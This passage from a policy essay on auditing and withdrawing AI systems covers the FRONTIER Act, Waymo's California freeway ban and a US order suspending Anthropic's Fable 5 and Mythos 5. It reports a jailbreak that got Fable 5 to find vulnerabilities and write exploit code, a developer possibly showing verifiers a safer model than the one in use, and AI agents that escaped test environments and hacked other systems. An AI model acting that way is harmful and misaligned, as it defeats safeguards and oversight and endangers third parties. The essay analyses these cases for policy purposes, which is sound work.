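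The verification rules might also take effect late or never. Developers would have to hire a verifier only from a year after the Department of Commerce licenses the first one able to take on a client, so if it licenses nobody, no developer has to comply. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the job would go to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. An online essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill dropped the $100 million a year and the special pay for technical experts that the earlier draft authorised. Without specialists, the department would struggle to judge whether a verifier's methods work.

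### The bill's supporters, critics and rivals

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the parts of a federal bill that require outside review, and that this is the first time it has backed a federal mandate of this kind. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but noted some flaws.

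Many critics want stronger audits but object to the provisions that accompany them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* is more exact, noting that employees could use the bill's confidential channel to report a serious incident, but that nothing in the bill would stop their employer from sacking them. This lack of protection matters for audits too, because interviews are much less useful if staff are afraid to answer honestly.

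California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas or requiring their own audits of catastrophic risk. Local Law 144 would probably survive, because it binds employers and concerns discrimination. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to leave states free to go further. Its letter, published by ARI (2026), also called for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies.

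The bill had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page records its referral to House committees on 23 July. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee session in September and for new rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. If Congress doesn't pass a version by early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce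 it.

There are at least two rival proposals. A Senate bill from July (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. It defines a frontier model by its ability to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, rather than by computing power or revenue. This definition would cover a laboratory with no sales, but someone would have to test a model to know whether the law applied. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline for another bill on the same day as Trahan's update (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

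### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor whose client can replace her has a reason to be lenient, and a certificate from such an auditor can do more harm than no certificate. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to about 300,000 women. European law required an outside body to approve the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance, but never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. French government inspectors found the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

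TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. This was easy to do because the audit examined procedures and gave the company time to hide the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law had not generally required auditors like TÜV Rheinland to make surprise visits or test products, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. EU rules now require unannounced inspections of medical device makers at least once every five years. An AI developer could similarly mislead a verifier by showing it a safer version of a model than the one the developer's staff use. A surprise visit with access to the live system would make that harder.

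The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limits, and the plants then polluted less.

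The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the lottery contributed on its own. Smoke is also easier to check than a frontier developer's safeguards, because a second team can measure the same chimney, whereas two honest verifiers might disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

The FRONTIER Act adopts some of these remedies. A developer may not make the compliance auditor's pay depend on the result, verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Department of Commerce can order an extra assessment to check an earlier one. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it passed turns out to have inadequate safeguards. However, the developer still chooses and pays the verifier. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, wants a competitive market of verifiers. Competition might improve their methods, but verifiers could also compete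 by being lenient with their clients. Only a handful of developers are above the $5 billion line, so a verifier might have two clients and lose half its income by upsetting one.

The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would take the job, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But with this protection, verifiers' main reason to be careful is the threat of losing their licence, and only a well-staffed department could make that threat credible.

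Congress could instead have the Department of Commerce assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers, whom the bill already charges for registration. The main difficulty would be finding enough qualified people, because many who understand frontier models have worked for, or own shares in, the companies that make them. Requiring experts to sell their shares and barring them from auditing a recent employer would exclude fewer of them than a ban on anyone who has worked in the industry.

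## Restricting or withdrawing a system that fails in use

An auditor's warning only helps people if an authority can act on it while they are using the system. Suppose the vendor updates the applicant-ranking software in March, and the new version puts people who took time off to raise children near the bottom. An employer notices in May and tells the authority, which has four main options:

| Measure | What it means for the ranker | When it fits |
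|---|---|---|
| Fix | The vendor must correct the fault by a set date, and employers keep using the ranker | The harm is small, or recruiters can correct for it |
| Narrower use | Employers may no longer use it on applicants with career breaks | The authority knows where the fault matters |
| Suspension | Employers stop using it until the vendor shows that it works | The fault could affect anyone, or nobody knows its cause |
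| Withdrawal or recall | The vendor stops selling it and, in a recall, also disables the copies in use | A fix is unlikely, or the authority no longer trusts the vendor |

The authority can start with a mild measure and move to a stricter one if the vendor misses a deadline. If it suspends the system, it should also state what evidence would allow the system back into use, because otherwise the suspension is effectively a ban.

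### Reports and thresholds for action

Once the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers to report a serious incident within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlawful discrimination can count as a serious incident, so the vendor might have to report the March update. But the deadline runs from the day the provider learns of the incident, and rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

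Reports of near misses can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. They are much more useful when they include how often the system could have failed. A dozen driverless cars entering closed roads would be alarming if the fleet had encountered 100 closures, but much less so if it had encountered 100,000.

A threshold for action also has to allow for chance. If an authority approved the ranker on condition that it misplaced no more than 1% of applicants, a ranker exactly at the limit would misplace 20 out of 2,000 on average. If the authority suspended it whenever an auditor found more than 20 errors, this compliant ranker would be suspended in about four vacancies out of ten. A threshold of 30 errors would reduce that to about 2% of vacancies, and would still catch a ranker with twice the permitted error rate about 95% of the time. When failures could kill people, an authority can't wait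 for 30, so it has to act after a few incidents and accept more false alarms.

### Waymo and the California freeways

California's measures for driverless cars vary in severity. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, police can send a manufacturer a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, and local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can also limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in, when public safety requires it, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

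Limits like these are easy to add because a permit already depends on operating conditions. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, a manufacturer must identify the roads and conditions its cars are designed for and certify that they can't drive themselves on other roads or in other conditions. The standard for granting a permit is vaguer. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, testing must satisfy the DMV that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define.

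On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesman, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working.

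The November incidents mattered because they showed that Waymo's earlier corrections had not been enough. After similar incidents in May, the DMV had imposed restrictions and Waymo had stopped its freeway rides. In June the company filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its vehicles entering closed work zones. It later resumed freeway service in stages, beginning in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

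*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that the California DMV's freeway restriction covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Waymo also stopped freeway rides outside California, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

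Waymo said that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries and called the episodes "largely isolated", but that is a weak reason to wait. At a hypothetical rate of one worker hit per 100 incursions, 16 incursions would carry a 15% chance of at least one such accident. Waymo's good overall record also does not resolve the DMV's concern about construction workers.

Waymo's safety record does matter when judging what harm the restriction might cause. Some passengers who wanted a freeway ride will now take a car with a human driver. If human drivers crash more often on freeways than Waymo's cars do, the restriction could protect construction workers and still increase the total number of injuries. Checking this would require separate freeway crash rates, since Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes includes city streets.

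To return, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Potter found no published timeline, and "reliably" has no numerical threshold, though the DMV could set one. If the cars handled 300 varied closures correctly in a row, the agency could conclude with 95% confidence that they fail at fewer than 1% of closures like those. The restriction still lets Waymo collect this evidence with specialists behind the wheel, counting every time one has to take over.

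### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had no comparable permit to modify when it became worried in June 2026 about two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations that look for security flaws in software.

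| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 11 June | Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic cut off all users |
| 26 June | The department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to listed organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models |
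| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at about 5.30 p.m., and users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

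The order required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use the models anywhere in the world. It didn't directly forbid Anthropic to offer them to Americans, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Restricting access by nationality was an odd way to limit the danger, because an American can misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can.

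The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department cited a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model counts as an export at all. Export rules cover the "release" of a technology, but a person who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer, not the model's parameters. According to the essay, the department would probably reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

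Anthropic complied with the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5, but objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It added that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

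Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but some outsiders agreed with its conclusion. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

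Officials still had some reason to worry. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as dangerous because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users, so given a small gap in them, officials could wonder whether someone would soon find a larger one.

### Rival accounts of the motive

Trump adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. They may be describing different parts of the same day, since officials told Axios they had been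 talking to Anthropic for hours before the 1 p.m. call.

Other accounts involve foreign access. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their conversations. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* describes an earlier dispute over a South Korean company whose parent group has large interests in China. Anthropic had given the company access to Mythos, then revoked it as soon as the White House asked.

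Some observers suspected retaliation because, earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and the government had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* notes that the order did not mention cybersecurity. Several of these motives may have played a part. If the Commerce Department had been required to publish its reasons, even with secret details removed, outsiders could have tested them against the evidence.

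### The return of the models

Access to the models was restored in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, which makes sense if officials trusted the listed users more than they trusted Fable 5's safeguards.

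Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that government researchers tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. But the classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests, which makes the product less useful.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The DMV was also vague about how Waymo could return, but it did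 name the ability Waymo has to demonstrate.

### Licensing without a statute

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump's executive order on voluntary testing had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Critics argued that the government had created a licensing system anyway. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of a licensing system, because officials acted after release, without agreed thresholds or a formal test. The essay accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in law.

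The government's next dealings with developers supported the critics' description. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration approved a broad launch in July. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that didn't cooperate.

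An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the government before release. A White House spokesman quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* said the administration was working with industry to balance innovation with national security. Neither statement cited a law requiring companies to ask the government first.

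On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would end the restriction. A statute could require an agency to answer these questions whenever it suspended a model. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

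A statute would probably slow the government down, which could be harmful in a real emergency. But it could let officials act first and justify the decision soon afterwards. For instance, a suspension could take effect at once and expire after seven days unless the agency gave its reasons and a judge extended it. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks without any such check.

### What degree of fragility justifies withdrawal

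Almost every capable model has some flaw, so finding one can't alone justify withdrawing the model. An authority needs to estimate how much extra harm the flaw will cause before the developer can fix it, and compare that with what users would lose without the model in the meantime.

Whether suspending a jailbroken model does more good than harm depends partly on whether attackers could use another model instead. In an invented example, 1,000 people a day try to use a jailbreak for attacks, one in ten succeeds, and each success does $20,000 of damage, for a total of $2 million a day. Suspending the model would cost its users $500,000 a day, which is worthwhile if the attackers have no alternative. If 95% of the successful attackers could do the same damage with another model, suspension would prevent only $100,000 of damage a day, less than it costs users.

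The number of attempts depends partly on how easily people can find the flaw. A technique that needs weeks of expert work is less urgent than one anyone can copy from a website, although a hostile government has experts and may need only one success. The damage depends partly on what the flaw lets people do, and an average can mislead. If one success in 100,000 could shut down a power grid, that possibility might matter more than all the other successes combined.

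The existence of comparable models is a good reason not to single out one company, but a weaker reason to do nothing. If five models share a dangerous flaw, withdrawing one achieves little compared with what fixing all five could achieve. A regulator should therefore test the other models before it acts, or soon afterwards if it can't wait.

The Fable 5 order affected a wide range of users. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that, according to a British member of parliament, hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some of those who lost access were defenders, who use such models to find security flaws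 before attackers do, so withdrawing a model can itself make attacks easier.

Anthropic has proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily people can obtain the technique. These cover most of what an authority needs to know about the harm, but when it chooses a measure it also has to consider what users would lose. The companies drafting the criteria have an interest in high thresholds, so a government should set its own thresholds, or at least have independent experts check the companies' thresholds.

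By these tests, the evidence now public doesn't justify withdrawing Fable 5 completely. The flaw was real, but it seems to have given users little that other models didn't offer. Officials knew less on 12 June, and a pause of a few days to investigate would be easier to defend.

Fable 5's safeguards already blocked some security requests, and the government could also have asked Anthropic to block all of them during the investigation, leaving the model available for other work. This narrower measure would have resembled the removal of Waymo's cars from freeways, but it is harder to carry out with a language model. A freeway is easy to recognise, whereas a jailbreak may work by getting a request past the system meant to recognise it.

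Withdrawals also affect whether companies report problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make laboratories less open with the government. A developer will probably report a fault honestly if it expects a quick fix to follow. If it expects to lose its main product within hours, it has a reason to investigate less thoroughly or describe its findings more vaguely. Penalties for hiding a fault should therefore be much harsher than the consequences of reporting it.

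### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU has written down a procedure for cases like this. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with increasingly strong measures:

1. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information.
2. It can evaluate the model itself, with access through an interface or to the source code.
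3. It can require the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern".
4. It can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and can make any resulting promises legally binding. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. Anthropic had no such procedure in June. But the Act doesn't specify how serious a concern must be before the Commission takes a model off the market, so a European company could face a similar argument about whether a narrow jailbreak was enough.

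These powers may soon be tested. In December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contained and tested their models. It also reported that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such tests.

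The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and that an agent breaking into a stranger's computer is no longer in a laboratory. The companies could answer that they never meant to run a real-world test. Even if the Commission won that argument, restricting sales would be a poor remedy for an accident during testing, because a company could withdraw a model from European customers and keep running the same tests on its own computers. Requirements for secure test environments would address the problem more directly.

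### Open weights and the limits of recall

A recall works only if somebody controls the copies of the system. Waymo can keep every car in its fleet off the freeway, and Anthropic cut off its users within hours because the models ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights has no such control over downloaded copies. An authority can order the developer to stop distributing the model, ask hosting sites to remove it and forbid businesses to use it, but these measures don't disable the copies that people already have.

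Fixes are limited in the same way when a model's weights are open. Anthropic's new classifier protected every Fable 5 user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a similar classifier, but an attacker will leave it out and can often also train away the refusals built into the model.

A model's weights can't be withdrawn once they are published, so an authority has to decide about an open-weight model before publication, and must consider flaws that people might find later as well as the known ones. To learn more first, the developer could offer the model through its own servers for a few months and publish the weights only if no serious problems appear. This delays the benefits of open weights, which include letting researchers examine a model and letting customers use it without depending on its developer.

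The Fable 5 order made that independence more attractive. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an appealing backup for some uses, especially when their developers publish them openly. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that could write the same demonstration as Fable 5, and Moonshot has published the weights of other Kimi models. If a government withdraws a model too readily, it may push users towards models with published weights, which no government can withdraw.
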